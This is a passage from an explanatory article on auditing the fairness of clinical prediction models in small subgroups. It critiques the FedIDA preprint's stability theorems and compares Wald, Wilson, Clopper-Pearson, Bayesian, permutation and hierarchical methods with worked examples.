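One test applied the bounds to logistic regression models with strong privacy protection and sex as the group attribute. With 99% probability, privacy changed fairness, measured as equal opportunity, by at most 10.4 percentage points for a model trained on 182,339 celebrity photographs, and by at most 0.17 points for one trained on about 1.5 million US census records. The bound shrinks in proportion to √p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training records. An auditor could use it to draw conclusions about a company's original model by inspecting a private version.

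None of this reduces sampling noise. Mangold and colleagues stress that they bound only the difference in fairness between two models, either of which may be very unfair. To compare the true fairness of one model with the estimated fairness of another, they have to add a separate sampling term, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the expected number of patients in each group and remains even if the two models are identical. The lemma also requires a minimum sample size, which is about 2,080 patients at 95% confidence for equalized odds in the running example, where sick patients from B make up 2% of the population.

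### Changing how a model generates images

*Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models* (Raghavan, Singh and Madabhushi, November 2026) applies similar reasoning to models that generate medical images. These models build an image in many small steps. Developers can use fewer steps to save time without retraining the model, but this changes the images slightly and may change any clinical measurement taken from them.

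Let D be the difference between two groups' average errors on a clinical task. If the error for a patient is a Lipschitz function of the image, with constant L, then

|new D − old D| ≤ L × (average image change in group A + average image change in group B)

With L = 2 and average image changes of 0.01 in one group and 0.03 in the other, D can change by at most 0.08. As Raghavan and colleagues point out, the inequality bounds only the change in the gap. If the original procedure was unfair, the new one may be just as unfair.

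They also ran a small experiment with an image model that takes the patient's age as an input. Reducing the number of steps from 40 to 5 raised the difference between two age settings by about 63% for one image measurement and lowered it by about 38% for another. The experiment used 16 random starting points for the generator, so its confidence intervals describe variation between generated images and not between patients. It also had no clinical reference values, so it could not measure D.

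The inequality may fail for the outcomes that matter most to a clinic. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a small change in an image can cause a large change in a thresholded diagnosis or in whether a blood vessel appears connected. For example, losing a few pixels can split one vessel into two while barely changing the share of the image that vessels cover. For such outcomes, L may not exist, and the developers would need to measure each group's errors again with the faster procedure, preferably on the same patients.

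## Checking a published stability guarantee: the FedIDA theorems

FedIDA is a method for training fairer clinical prediction models across several hospitals. The 2025 preprint that introduced it contains two theorems, which combine Lipschitz continuity with a concentration inequality. According to the first, the method very probably reduces a fairness metric, and according to the second, it also makes the metric vary less from one test set to the next. Some steps of the proofs are sound, but neither theorem follows from those steps.

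### The method and its patients

FedIDA builds on federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. In a standard version called FedAvg, each hospital trains the model on its own patients and a server averages the resulting models. FedIDA adds a penalty for treating groups differently. It also enlarges small groups with synthetic records, which are slightly altered versions of real ones, to give every combination of group and outcome the same number of records, N.

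The clinical experiment used data from 7,425 adults in North America who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and whose hearts restarted before they arrived. The model predicts which of them will leave hospital with good neurological function, so a "positive" case is a patient with a good outcome. *FairFML* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the same patients for an earlier method and reported 793 good outcomes (10.7%).

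The FedIDA team simulated hospitals by dividing the patients into four sites that differ in age and race, and set aside 20% of each site's patients for testing. Li and colleagues had also simulated their sites, because they lacked suitable collaborators.

If the four sites are equal in size, each has about 371 test patients. Asian women make up 0.8% of the third site, or about 3 people in its test set. Their 5.9% rate of good outcomes is consistent with one good outcome among 17 patients. That one patient is in the test set in about one random split in five, and in the other splits the sensitivity for Asian women at this site is undefined.

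None of the Hispanic women at the same site had a good outcome, so the site has no real record to alter for that combination, although the proof assigns N records to every combination.

### The two theorems

Let K be the number of subgroups, L the metric's Lipschitz constant and δ the accepted probability of failure. Theorem 1 is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

metric on balanced data ≤ metric on original data − ε + L√(K ln(1/δ) / (2N))

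Here ε is the average improvement from balancing. The last term is the slack, which allows for sampling noise.

Theorem 2 concerns repeated test sets:

variance with FedIDA ≤ variance with the baseline method − Ω(1/N)

Ω(1/N) means an amount that is at least some positive constant times 1/N once N is large enough. The metric would therefore always be more stable with FedIDA than without it.

### The slack exceeds the improvement

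The slack comes from the one-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality, with a bounded difference of L/N for each of the K × N records. The squares of these differences add up to KL²/N.

This step is correct for independent records, fixed group sizes and a fixed model. But FedIDA trains the model on the synthetic records, and the calculation does not account for how replacing one of them could change the model and therefore the rates of all the groups.

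Even where the bound applies, it is too wide to be useful here. With K = 8, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and 100 records per subgroup, the slack is 0.35. In the cardiac arrest experiment, the demographic parity gap of a logistic regression model was 0.174 with FedAvg and 0.133 with FedIDA, a difference of only 0.041. Reducing the slack to 0.041 would take about 7,130 records per subgroup, or 57,000 in total, which is more than seven times the number of patients in the study.

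The FedIDA team argues that 1 − δ should be close to 1 in practice because the experiments consistently showed improvements. But according to the formula, with 100 records per subgroup and an average improvement of 0.041, the slack stays below the improvement only if 1 − δ is at most about 4%. The experiments may well show a real improvement, but Theorem 1 adds almost no evidence for it.

K = 8 is also too low. The cardiac data have eight combinations of race and gender, but the proof also balances the outcomes, which makes 16 subgroups. With 100 records in each, the slack rises to 0.49.

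The size in the denominator matters even more. The appendix uses L/N for the effect of one record, which is correct only because it assumes every subgroup has N records. If the groups are unequal, the smallest group's size must replace N. Dividing L by the total number of records (n = 800 in the first calculation) would shrink the slack to 0.043, which is close to the measured improvement and would make the theorem look far more informative than it is.

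### An improvement that the proof assumes

Theorem 1 requires ε to be positive. The proof justifies this only briefly, on the grounds that the metric depends on group averages and balancing reduces sampling bias. A model that gives every patient the same prediction is a counterexample. Its gap is zero on both the original and the balanced data, so ε cannot be positive.

A deeper problem is that the inequality compares the same model's results on two datasets, so a smaller gap on the second dataset would not make the model any fairer.

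Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in each of two groups, but 10% of patients in one group have a good outcome and 30% in the other. The positive prediction rates are then 19.25% and 32.75%, a gap of 13.5 points. If synthetic records bring the share of good outcomes to 50% in each group, both rates become 46.25% and the gap disappears, even though the model has not changed and the gap among real patients is still 13.5 points.

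Balancing cannot produce even this apparent gain for sensitivity, which depends only on how the model classifies the positive cases in a group. Adding more cases of the same kind leaves its true value unchanged. Larger groups reduce the upward bias of a measured gap only if the additional records come from real patients.

Retraining on balanced data can make a model fairer, but showing this requires further assumptions. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, derive such a result for the sensitivity gap between two groups. They compare a model trained on the original data with one trained on balanced data and evaluate both on the true population.

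Their theorem requires, among other things, that positive cases are rarer in the disadvantaged group and that this group is overrepresented among the positive cases just below the decision boundary. Balancing moves the boundary, so the model detects more of those cases. The guaranteed improvement is the sum of three terms, for unequal outcome rates, unequal group sizes and the overall rarity of positive cases, minus a penalty:

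improvement ≥ gain from balancing − C√(generator error)

The generator error measures how much the synthetic records differ from real ones, and C is a constant. If they differ enough, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Balancing also might not close the gap completely, because positive cases in the two groups may differ in ways that changing their numbers can't remove.

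Ma and colleagues also ran simulations in which they cut the number of positive cases in one group from 1,500 to 30. Balanced training gave a much smaller sensitivity gap over most of that range, but the results became unstable near the lower end. Many clinical subgroups have that few positive cases or fewer. The cardiac arrest data contain an average of 25 good outcomes per site and subgroup, before any patients go into the test set.

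### A lower bound that does not exist

The proof of Theorem 2 starts by bounding the variance of the metric. If every subgroup in the test set has N patients, the variance is at most L²K/N for a suitable L. This bound is quite loose because the proof allows predictions between −1 and 1. For predictions between 0 and 1, as in the theorem itself, the bound can be tightened to L²K/(4N).

To show that FedIDA reduces the variance, the proof also needs a lower bound on the baseline's variance. It uses L²/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. But Lipschitz continuity only limits how much a metric can change, so it can't provide a lower bound. The constant model is also a counterexample here, because its gap is zero in every test set, so its variance is zero.

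The supposed minimum can exceed the largest possible variance. In the running example, with L = 1, the proof gives the demographic parity gap a variance of at least 1/30, or about 0.033, but the Efron-Stein inequality limits it to at most ¼(1/30 + 1/270), or about 0.009. The subtraction that follows in the proof is done correctly but starts from this false minimum.

A second error is that the proof uses N as the group size for FedIDA and n_min for the baseline, on the grounds that oversampling ensures balanced test groups. Oversampling the training data does not change who is in the test set. If both models are tested on the same patients, their denominators are identical, and balanced test sets would help the baseline as much as FedIDA.

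With equal denominators, a fairer model can have a noisier gap. Suppose a baseline model gives positive predictions to 10% of group B and 30% of group A. With 30 patients in group B and 270 in group A, the standard error of the gap is 6.1 points. A fairer model that gives positive predictions to 30% of both groups has no true gap, but its standard error is 8.8 points, because group B's rate has a larger variance at 30% than at 10%.

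### Synthetic records are not new patients

Some researchers do balance their test sets. *MultiFair* (2025), which presents a method for medical classification, sampled from the smaller groups with replacement in its training, validation and test data until every group was as large as the largest one. It reports that performance remained similar.

Copying records makes a test group look larger without adding information. For example, an analyst might draw 100 records with replacement from the 3 patients in a group whose true rate of positive predictions is 30%. The variance formula with n = 100 gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the actual standard error over repeated test sets is 26.7 points. This is slightly more than the 26.5 points for the 3 original patients, because the resampling adds some noise.

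In training, oversampling mainly changes how much each group counts. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), which examines a heart failure algorithm, shows that resampling each group up to the size of the largest gives the same expected training objective as weighting every group equally. Synthetic records can do more if they cover plausible cases missing from the data or, as Ma and colleagues point out, if the generator has learned from outside data. Slightly altering a hospital's own records adds no outside data.

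Ma and colleagues derive a guarantee for choosing how many synthetic records to add, and it has the same limit. Apart from a term for generator error, the estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√n_min, where n_min is now the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome in any training or validation part. They calculate fairness only on real validation patients.

Oversampling can also harm a federated model. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, predicted in-hospital deaths with and without synthetic cases, using a different generator from FedIDA's. They included only sites with at least 100 deaths. Even so, adding synthetic cases lowered the AUC by an average of 0.051 across 12 care units of one hospital and about 0.019 across 49 separate hospitals. In the care units, synthetic cases typically made up 96% of a unit's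 positive training cases. In both settings, weighting the rare cases more heavily or doing nothing worked better than adding synthetic cases.

Synthetic cases can also distort predicted probabilities. In the care units, one model that Tertulino and colleagues trained with synthetic cases had an AUC of 0.82, but at a threshold of 0.5 it predicted death for 84% of the patients, when about 2% died. A model that predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone can have a small parity gap for that reason alone.

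The FedIDA results allow a rough check of whether a general rise in positive predictions explains the gains. Dividing the parity gap by one minus the parity ratio gives the highest group's positive prediction rate. Doing the same with the averages over sites gives a weighted average of those highest rates. This average rises from 42% to 51% for logistic regression but falls from 39% to 35% for a neural network, so a general rise cannot explain all the gains.

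### The measured gains and their spread

The table shows averages over the four cardiac arrest sites, with the standard deviation between sites in brackets.

| Model and training | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Demographic parity ratio | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, FedAvg | 0.885 | 0.174 (0.122) | 0.581 (0.099) | 0.180 (0.097) | 0.348 (0.037) |
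| Logistic regression, FedIDA | 0.856 | 0.133 (0.081) | 0.741 (0.050) | 0.136 (0.081) | 0.280 (0.043) |
| Neural network, FedAvg | 0.880 | 0.164 (0.058) | 0.577 (0.096) | 0.118 (0.027) | 0.386 (0.147) |
| Neural network, FedIDA | 0.851 | 0.122 (0.059) | 0.654 (0.104) | 0.084 (0.023) | 0.333 (0.124) |

The team also tested FedIDA on the Adult income data, and on both datasets with a personalised form of FedAvg. That makes eight comparisons with four fairness metrics each. All 32 averages improved, though these results are not independent because the comparisons share data. The AUC fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.038. The results do not include the sensitivity gap, which for these patients would depend on the few good outcomes in each group.

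The penalty seems to improve demographic parity more than oversampling does. In the cardiac data, oversampling alone reduced the gap from 0.174 to 0.161, while the stronger of two penalties, used without oversampling, reduced it to 0.139. In Theorem 1, the improvement comes from balancing, and there is no term for the penalty.

The preprint presents the smaller standard deviations as support for Theorem 2. However, 9 of the 32 standard deviations increased, 6 on the Adult data and 3 on the cardiac data. For example, with logistic regression and personalised FedAvg, the standard deviation of the demographic parity ratio on the Adult data rose from 0.102 to 0.115.

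A standard deviation calculated from four sites is very uncertain. If the values are roughly normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. For the parity gap of logistic regression with FedIDA, the interval is 0.05 to 0.30, which includes the baseline's 0.122.

Theorem 2 also describes variation across repeated test sets from one population, whereas these standard deviations measure variation across four cardiac sites that the team made different on purpose. For comparison, Li and colleagues tested a single centrally trained model on four sites that differed in patient age. The parity gap between men and women ranged from 4.6 to 19.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. If the model predicted a good outcome for about 30% of patients, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 4 points. Noise would then account for roughly a third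 of the variance, and most of the rest would reflect real differences between the sites.

The cardiac results probably do not compare all eight combinations of race and gender, although the preprint cites them as evidence that the method works with K = 8. At the third site, two of the eight groups would have about 3 test patients each. If the model predicted a good outcome for 30% of every group, at least one group would have no positive predictions in about 60% of test sets, making the parity ratio zero. But with FedAvg and logistic regression, the average ratio of 0.581 and standard deviation of 0.099 mean that none of the four sites had a ratio below 0.4. The results more likely compare broader groups, as in the Adult experiment, where the team reduced race to two categories.

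### A checklist for stability guarantees

- Identify what varies in the theorem (the patients, the group sizes or the model) and check that the experiment varies the same thing.
- Count the real, independent patients in the denominator of each group rate, and leave out copies and synthetic records.
- Work out how much replacing one patient in the smallest group can change the metric. The theorem's value must be at least as large.
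- Look for the step that proves an improvement. If a positive ε appears without a derivation, treat it as an assumption.
- Check that both sides of a comparison use the same test population.
- When a proof subtracts one variance from another, make sure it has a valid lower bound for the larger one.
- Try a model that gives everyone the same prediction, and a group with no positive cases.
- Insert the smallest test group's size and compare the slack with the measured improvement.

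## Choosing an interval or test for a small subgroup

Concentration bounds are wide, so an analyst with one finished test set usually wants a narrower interval that still contains the true value about as often as it should. In the running example, the model caught 5 of the 6 sick patients in group B and 43 of the 54 in group A. The usual methods give very different intervals for these counts.

### Five out of six

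Most software reports the normal approximation, or Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 5 of 6, the estimated standard error is 15 percentage points and the interval runs from 54% to 113%. Cutting it off at 100% removes the impossible values but not the more serious problem that the formula calculates the standard error from the estimate p̂ itself.

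Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the normal approximation and drops that trust. It consists of every candidate rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error now comes from the candidate value, so an estimate of 100% no longer makes it zero. For 5 of 6, the interval is 44% to 97%.

The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson (1934) uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. With 5 detections among 6 patients, it excludes any candidate sensitivity at which the probability of 5 or more detections, or of 5 or fewer, is below 2.5%. The lower end is 36%, because at that sensitivity the probability of at least 5 detections is 2.5%. The upper end is 99.6%.

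A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the analyst sees the data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 5 detections and 1 miss, the posterior (the updated distribution) has a density proportional to p⁵(1 − p), where p is the sensitivity, and its central 95% runs from 42% to 96%. An analyst who accepts the prior can say that the true sensitivity lies in this range with 95% probability, but an ordinary confidence interval does not justify that statement.

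The table adds Hoeffding's bound and the percentile bootstrap. The last column shows how often each interval would contain a true sensitivity of 80% across repeated test sets with six sick patients each.

| Method | Interval for 5 of 6 | Interval for 6 of 6 | Contains a true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 54% to 113% | 100% to 100% | 72% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 50% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 72% |
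| Wilson | 44% to 97% | 61% to 100% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 42% to 96% | 59% to 100% | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 36% to 100% | 54% to 100% | 98% |
| Hoeffding | 28% to 100% | 45% to 100% | 99.8% |

If the model caught all six patients, every bootstrap resample also shows six out of six, and the interval has zero width. With a true sensitivity of 80%, the model catches all six in 26% of test sets, which accounts for nearly all of the bootstrap's failures. More resamples don't help, because the missing information is about patients not in the test set.

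The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals have the same coverage at a true rate of 80%, but not at every rate. If the true sensitivity is 98%, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain it only when the model catches all six patients, which happens in 89% of test sets. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains it in 99% of test sets, and its coverage is at least 95% for any true rate, so it is the safer choice for a formal claim. Wilson's interval is narrower and better suited to describing which rates are plausible.

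### Intervals for the gap

Checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap is a poor test of the gap, because they can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so the gap needs its own interval. Here are four for B's sensitivity minus A's, which is estimated at +3.7 points.

| Method | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −28 to +35 |
| Newcombe, from two Wilson intervals | −37 to +22 |
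| Bayesian, uniform priors | −38 to +21 |
| McDiarmid | −55 to +62 |

Robert Newcombe's method calculates an interval for the gap from the distances between each group's estimate and its Wilson limits. The gap's lower limit uses B's lower limit and A's upper limit, because the gap would be lower if B's sensitivity were lower or A's were higher. B's lower limit is 39.7 points below its estimate, and A's upper limit is 8.6 points above its estimate. The square root of the sum of the squares of these distances is 40.6, so the gap's lower limit is 3.7 − 40.6, or about −37 points.

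The normal interval is symmetric around the estimate, while Newcombe's and the Bayesian interval extend further below it than above, because a sensitivity of 83% is much closer to 100% than to 0%. This difference matters when the main concern in an audit is that the model performs badly for B, because the normal interval stops at a deficit of 28 points, although the data are compatible with a deficit of 37.

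### What a permutation test tests

A permutation test does not need a formula for the standard error. The analyst shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

A test of sensitivity should shuffle only the 60 sick patients, of whom the model caught 48. It caught 5 of the 6 in B and 43 of the 54 in A, which gives a p-value of 1 because every other way of dividing the 48 detections between the groups produces a gap at least as large. If the model had caught 3 of B's 6 and still 43 of A's 54, the p-value would be 0.13. With 2 of 6, it would be 0.03.

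This version is exact for the hypothesis of equal sensitivity. Each sick patient contributes a 0 or a 1, so if the two groups have the same rate of 1s, their results have the same distribution. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) explains that other designs test a stronger hypothesis than the analyst intends. Shuffling the group labels of all patients, sick and healthy, tests whether the groups have identical distributions of features and outcomes. Those distributions can differ even when the model is equally sensitive for both groups.

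DiCiccio and colleagues simulated such a case with 200 people per group. Positives made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the model caught 90% of them in each. Because the true rates were equal, a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of samples, but a test that shuffled group labels across everyone found one in 12.2%. This happened because shuffling evens out the number of positives in each group. The real groups have about 160 and 40 positives, which gives the gap a standard error of 5.3 points. After shuffling, each group has about 100, and the standard error falls to 4.2 points. A two-sided test calibrated to the smaller standard error would reject in about 12% of samples, very close to the simulated rate.

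The remedy is to "studentize" the gap by dividing it by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after every shuffle. This brought the rejection rate to 4.9%, compared with 10.8% for a basic bootstrap. Studentizing also works for AUC, where equal values do not imply equal distributions of scores.

But studentizing relies on large samples. In the running example, about a quarter of the shuffles would assign six detected patients to B, which would make B's estimated variance zero. With so few patients, it is better to shuffle only the sick and leave the gap unscaled.

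### Tests that adapt to the group's size

Ferrara and colleagues choose between a large-sample test and a Bayesian one based on the counts. Their main metric is the gap in positive prediction rates between a subgroup and everyone else. They count positive and negative predictions inside and outside the subgroup, which gives four cells. If every cell contains at least 30 people, they divide the gap by its estimated standard error and compare the result with the normal distribution. Otherwise they use the Bayesian test.

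The Bayesian version models the four counts with a multinomial distribution, which generalises the binomial to more than two categories. The prior on the four cell probabilities is a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which every combination that adds up to 1 is equally plausible. The posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with the observed counts added to the prior's parameters. A computer draws many sets of probabilities from the posterior, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. The test reports a disparity if that interval excludes zero.

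This procedure, applied only to sick patients, gives the Bayesian interval of −38 to +21 points in the table above, because a flat Dirichlet prior on four cells implies independent uniform priors on the two rates. The cells in the running example hold 5, 1, 43 and 11 patients, which falls far short of what the large-sample test requires. At a sensitivity of 80%, B would need about 150 sick patients to have 30 misses.

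The limit of 30 for the large-sample test is a rule of thumb, but Ferrara and colleagues checked it on the Adult income data. Across all subgroups and 20 splits, a limit of 1 led to 1,159 reported disparities, a limit of 5 to 1,118, and limits of 10 or more to about 1,097. Using the large-sample test on the smallest groups therefore added about 60 findings.

One of those groups, girls under 18 in the racial category "other", had two members in the test data. The normal interval for their gap was about one point wide, from −20.4 to −19.2 points, and the bootstrap gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

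That interval is suitably wide, but it excludes the observed gap of about −20 points, because cutting 2.5% from each end of the posterior always removes a rate of exactly zero. The uniform prior also acts like one extra positive and one extra negative prediction per group, which raises the estimated rate for two people from 0% to 25%. In data where only about 20% of people receive a favourable prediction, this makes a tiny group look better treated than average. With a prior based on the training data, the interval became −24.0 to +1.4 points. For the 1,522 Black people in the same data, the choice of prior hardly mattered.

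The Bayesian intervals, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as calibrated for any sample size, are calibrated on average over true rates drawn from the prior. Coverage at a particular rate can differ from the nominal level, as the 89% coverage at a sensitivity of 98% shows.

### The resolution limit

Some groups are too small for any result to count as significant. Ferrara and colleagues call the minimum size needed the resolution limit. If a model gives a negative prediction to 90% of the population, even a subgroup whose members all get negative predictions needs at least 35 members for their test to classify it as disadvantaged.

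The posterior explains the number. If all n members have negative predictions, the upper end of the 95% interval for the group's positive prediction rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

For 34 members, the interval's upper end is slightly above the population rate of 10%, and for 35 it is 9.7%. This comparison treats the population rate as known, which is reasonable when the rest of the test set is large.

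A smaller group is enough to detect a disparity when negative predictions are less common in the population. In a group of 10, 9 members must have negative predictions if the population rate is 50%, and 6 if it is 30%.

The limit depends on whether the aim is to show that group B is worse off or better off. Suppose the sensitivity outside B is known to be 80%. With six sick patients in B, we can conclude that B is worse off only if the model catches at most two of them. If B's true sensitivity were 50%, a serious deficit, that would happen in only 34% of such test sets. We could not conclude that B is better off even if the model caught all six. That would require at least 16 sick patients, all of them caught.

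In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the region below the limit a "no-power zone". Auditors should report a group in this zone as untested.

### Many groups at once

The union bound makes the intervals for many groups valid simultaneously, but it does not account for the overlap between groups such as "women" and "Black women", whose sampling errors tend to be correlated.

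Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take the overlap into account. They define a group's disparity as its average result minus a benchmark, for example the average over everyone. Each resample of the whole test set shows how far every group's disparity moves from its original estimate. They weight these movements by group size, so that the tiniest groups don't drown out the rest, and record the largest one. The 95th percentile of this largest movement, t*, then gives a lower bound for every group:

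lower bound = estimated disparity − t* / (group's share of the data)²

Since t* covers the largest movement, all the bounds hold simultaneously, but small groups get much larger corrections. B makes up 10% of the sick patients and A 90%, so B's correction would be 81 times as large as A's. A rescaled version makes the correction proportional to one over the square root of the group's share, at least for groups above a chosen minimum such as 1% of the data. B's correction is then three times A's.

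The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the test set grows. In simulations with 100 or 200 records, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time. Cherian and Candès also advise against estimating each group's variance separately, because doing so makes the bounds less valid in small samples. With one overall variance, a group with six detections out of six does not get a zero-width bound, although the resamples still contain none of that group's own noise.

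The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags badly served groups with a weaker guarantee. It sorts the groups' p-values and chooses a cut-off that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. With a limit of 10%, it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 in the COMPAS data as having a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. The theory behind the procedure assumes that no group is vanishingly small and that results vary within every group. A group of six with identical results violates the second assumption.

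Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace resampling with reweighting. Every record gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and their product is largest when they are all equal. To test a candidate disparity, the method considers the weights that would give the data exactly that disparity and picks the set with the largest product. The more unequal these weights have to be, the less compatible the candidate is with the data. In large samples, twice the drop in the logarithm of the product from its equal-weight value follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group, which sets the cut-off for rejecting a candidate.

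With 5 detections out of 6, reweighting gives an interval of about 45% to 99%. With 6 out of 6, it fails as the bootstrap does, because every weighted average of six detections is 100%.

In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 records and at most 10 groups, the method's 95% regions contained the true disparities 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version of the method ran in under a second, while the bootstrap took 20 minutes. These groups had at least 200 members on average, so the results are weak evidence of how either method would perform on a group of 6 or 30.

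A bigger problem is that Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval contains zero. In the running example, the interval is −37 to +22 points, so the model would pass, and it would pass even more easily if B had fewer patients. Cherian and Candès instead certify a group only if its bound shows that the disparity is within a stated tolerance.

The theory also has a gap. Tang and colleagues state that the chi-squared result still holds when the benchmark is estimated, but an estimated benchmark has its own sampling noise. Their 95% interval for the difference in positive predictive value between Black and White defendants is 1.8 to 5.8 points, a margin of 2 points. That is the margin for a single rate of about 63% measured on 2,174 people, the sample size they give for both groups together. For a difference between two groups totaling 2,174 people, the margin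 would be at least 4 points, and the interval would include zero. Cherian and Candès avoid this problem by recalculating the benchmark in every resample.

### Borrowing from similar groups

If the data from a group's own patients are inconclusive, an analyst can borrow information from elsewhere, but this may make a real difference look smaller than it is. Each method's assumptions about the small group determine which differences it may understate.

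Foulds and colleagues assume that the effects of attributes such as race and gender are mostly additive. Their hierarchical model predicts a group's log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) by summing a separate effect for each attribute. It then adds a deviation for each combination of attributes, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates from all groups. A large group's estimate can deviate freely from the prediction, but a small group's estimate stays close to it unless the group's data are extreme.

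One test of the hierarchical model used 1% of the Adult data and measured the largest log ratio between any two groups' outcome probabilities. Estimates from raw counts missed the reference value by 2.1 on average, or a factor of eight in the ratio, while the hierarchical model missed it by 0.34. On the COMPAS data, the hierarchical model reduced the raw-count error only from 0.54 to 0.39, and a plain Bayesian logistic regression without the deviations did better, at 0.21. The reference value was the median of all the models' estimates on full-size samples, so a model's score depends partly on how well it agrees with the others. In a separate test with a known true value, the hierarchical model was among the closest.

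A simplified calculation shows how such a model can hide a disparity. Suppose similar groups suggest a sensitivity of 80% for group B, and groups typically deviate from such predictions by 5 points. The model catches only 3 of B's 6 sick patients. B's own estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, and the weight it receives is

5² / (5² + 16.3²) = 0.09

The combined estimate is 77%. If the true sensitivity is 50%, pooling has shrunk a 30-point deficit to less than 3 points. With 54 sick patients and the same observed rate, the subgroup's own rate would get a weight of 0.46 and the combined estimate would be 66%. Analysts should therefore print the raw counts next to any pooled estimate.

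Herlihy and Dudík make a similar trade with their structured regression, which is safe as long as a small group's performance follows a pattern the regression can represent. If a model fails on older Black women but not on older people, Black people or women in general, a regression without a term for that combination attributes a small part of the failure to each of those broader groups.

*Model-based metrics* (2021) borrows information across groups by modeling the classifier's scores. Its "evaluation model" describes how the scores are distributed, given a patient's true condition, group and other characteristics. Sensitivity is then the share of the fitted distribution for sick patients that lies above the threshold. This uses more information than counting detections, because it distinguishes a score of 0.51 from a score of 0.95.

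If scores among the sick follow a normal distribution and its standard deviation can be taken from the other groups, a sensitivity of 80% estimated from six patients has a standard error of about 11 points instead of 16. Doubling the number of patients would reduce the error by about as much. But the estimate can be wrong if the scores are not normally distributed. For example, if 70% of B's sick patients score 0.8 and the other 30%, perhaps with an unusual form of the disease, score 0.4, the true sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 is 70%. A normal curve with the correct mean of 0.68 and a borrowed standard deviation of 0.15 gives 88%. *Model-based metrics* includes a step for checking the fit, but a second cluster is rarely detectable from six scores.

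### Patients without labels or outcomes

Hospitals often have scores for many patients whose true condition nobody has verified. Ji and colleagues use these unlabelled patients to reduce the noise in fairness metrics. Their method needs calibrated scores, meaning that one in five patients with a score of 0.2 is sick. The sum of calibrated scores then estimates how many patients are sick without diagnosing them. Since the raw scores may be off, a hierarchical Bayesian model first uses the labelled patients to correct the scores within each group. Across several standard fairness datasets, this gave more accurate estimates than the labelled data alone.

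Suppose group B has 100 unlabelled patients. The model flags 20 of them with a score of 0.8 each and gives the other 80 a score of 0.05. Treating the scores as probabilities, we expect 16 of the flagged patients and 4 of the rest to be sick, so the estimated sensitivity is 80%. If 15% of the unflagged patients are in fact sick, the model misses 12 instead of 4, and the true sensitivity is 57%. Detecting this error requires labelled patients, because the model gives low scores to the sick patients it misses, and the estimate treats those low scores as evidence that the patients are healthy. Among 24 labelled, unflagged patients from B, the expected number of sick patients is 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second, and an observed count of 2 would be consistent with either.

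Treatment creates another kind of missing outcome. If a hospital treats the patients whom a model flags, nobody sees what would have happened to them otherwise. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, estimate the counterfactual false negative rate, the share of patients the model fails to flag among those who would have had a bad outcome without treatment. They rewrite it for a group as

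group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of the missed patients) / (group's share of all patients who would have had a bad outcome)

Rewriting alone adds no information. In the running example, ignoring treatment, the model missed 12 of 60 sick patients, or 20%. B had 1 of the 12 missed patients and 6 of the 60 sick patients, so the formula gives 20% × (1/12)/(1/10) = 16.7%. This is the same rate as the original one miss in six.

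The precision comes from estimating the two shares with statistical models fitted to patients of all groups. This assumes that group membership doesn't help predict the untreated outcome once the recorded characteristics are known. The assumption could fail if one group has more undiagnosed illness at the same recorded values. The pooled model would then underestimate bad outcomes among that group's unflagged patients, which are the errors the audit is meant to find. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates still performed well in simulations that violated the assumption, but those simulations covered only the violations they chose to test.

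They applied the method to a COVID-19 risk model with 3,649 patients. It narrowed the interval for Black patients considerably, although only 11 of them were in the false negative cell. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5% of the data, or about 55 people, and their interval still ran from 0 to 1. The researchers also had records of 8,449 other patients without risk scores, which could help predict group membership. The procedure gave these records a weight of only 0.4% because adding them did little to improve the predictions.

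### Noise measured on the majority

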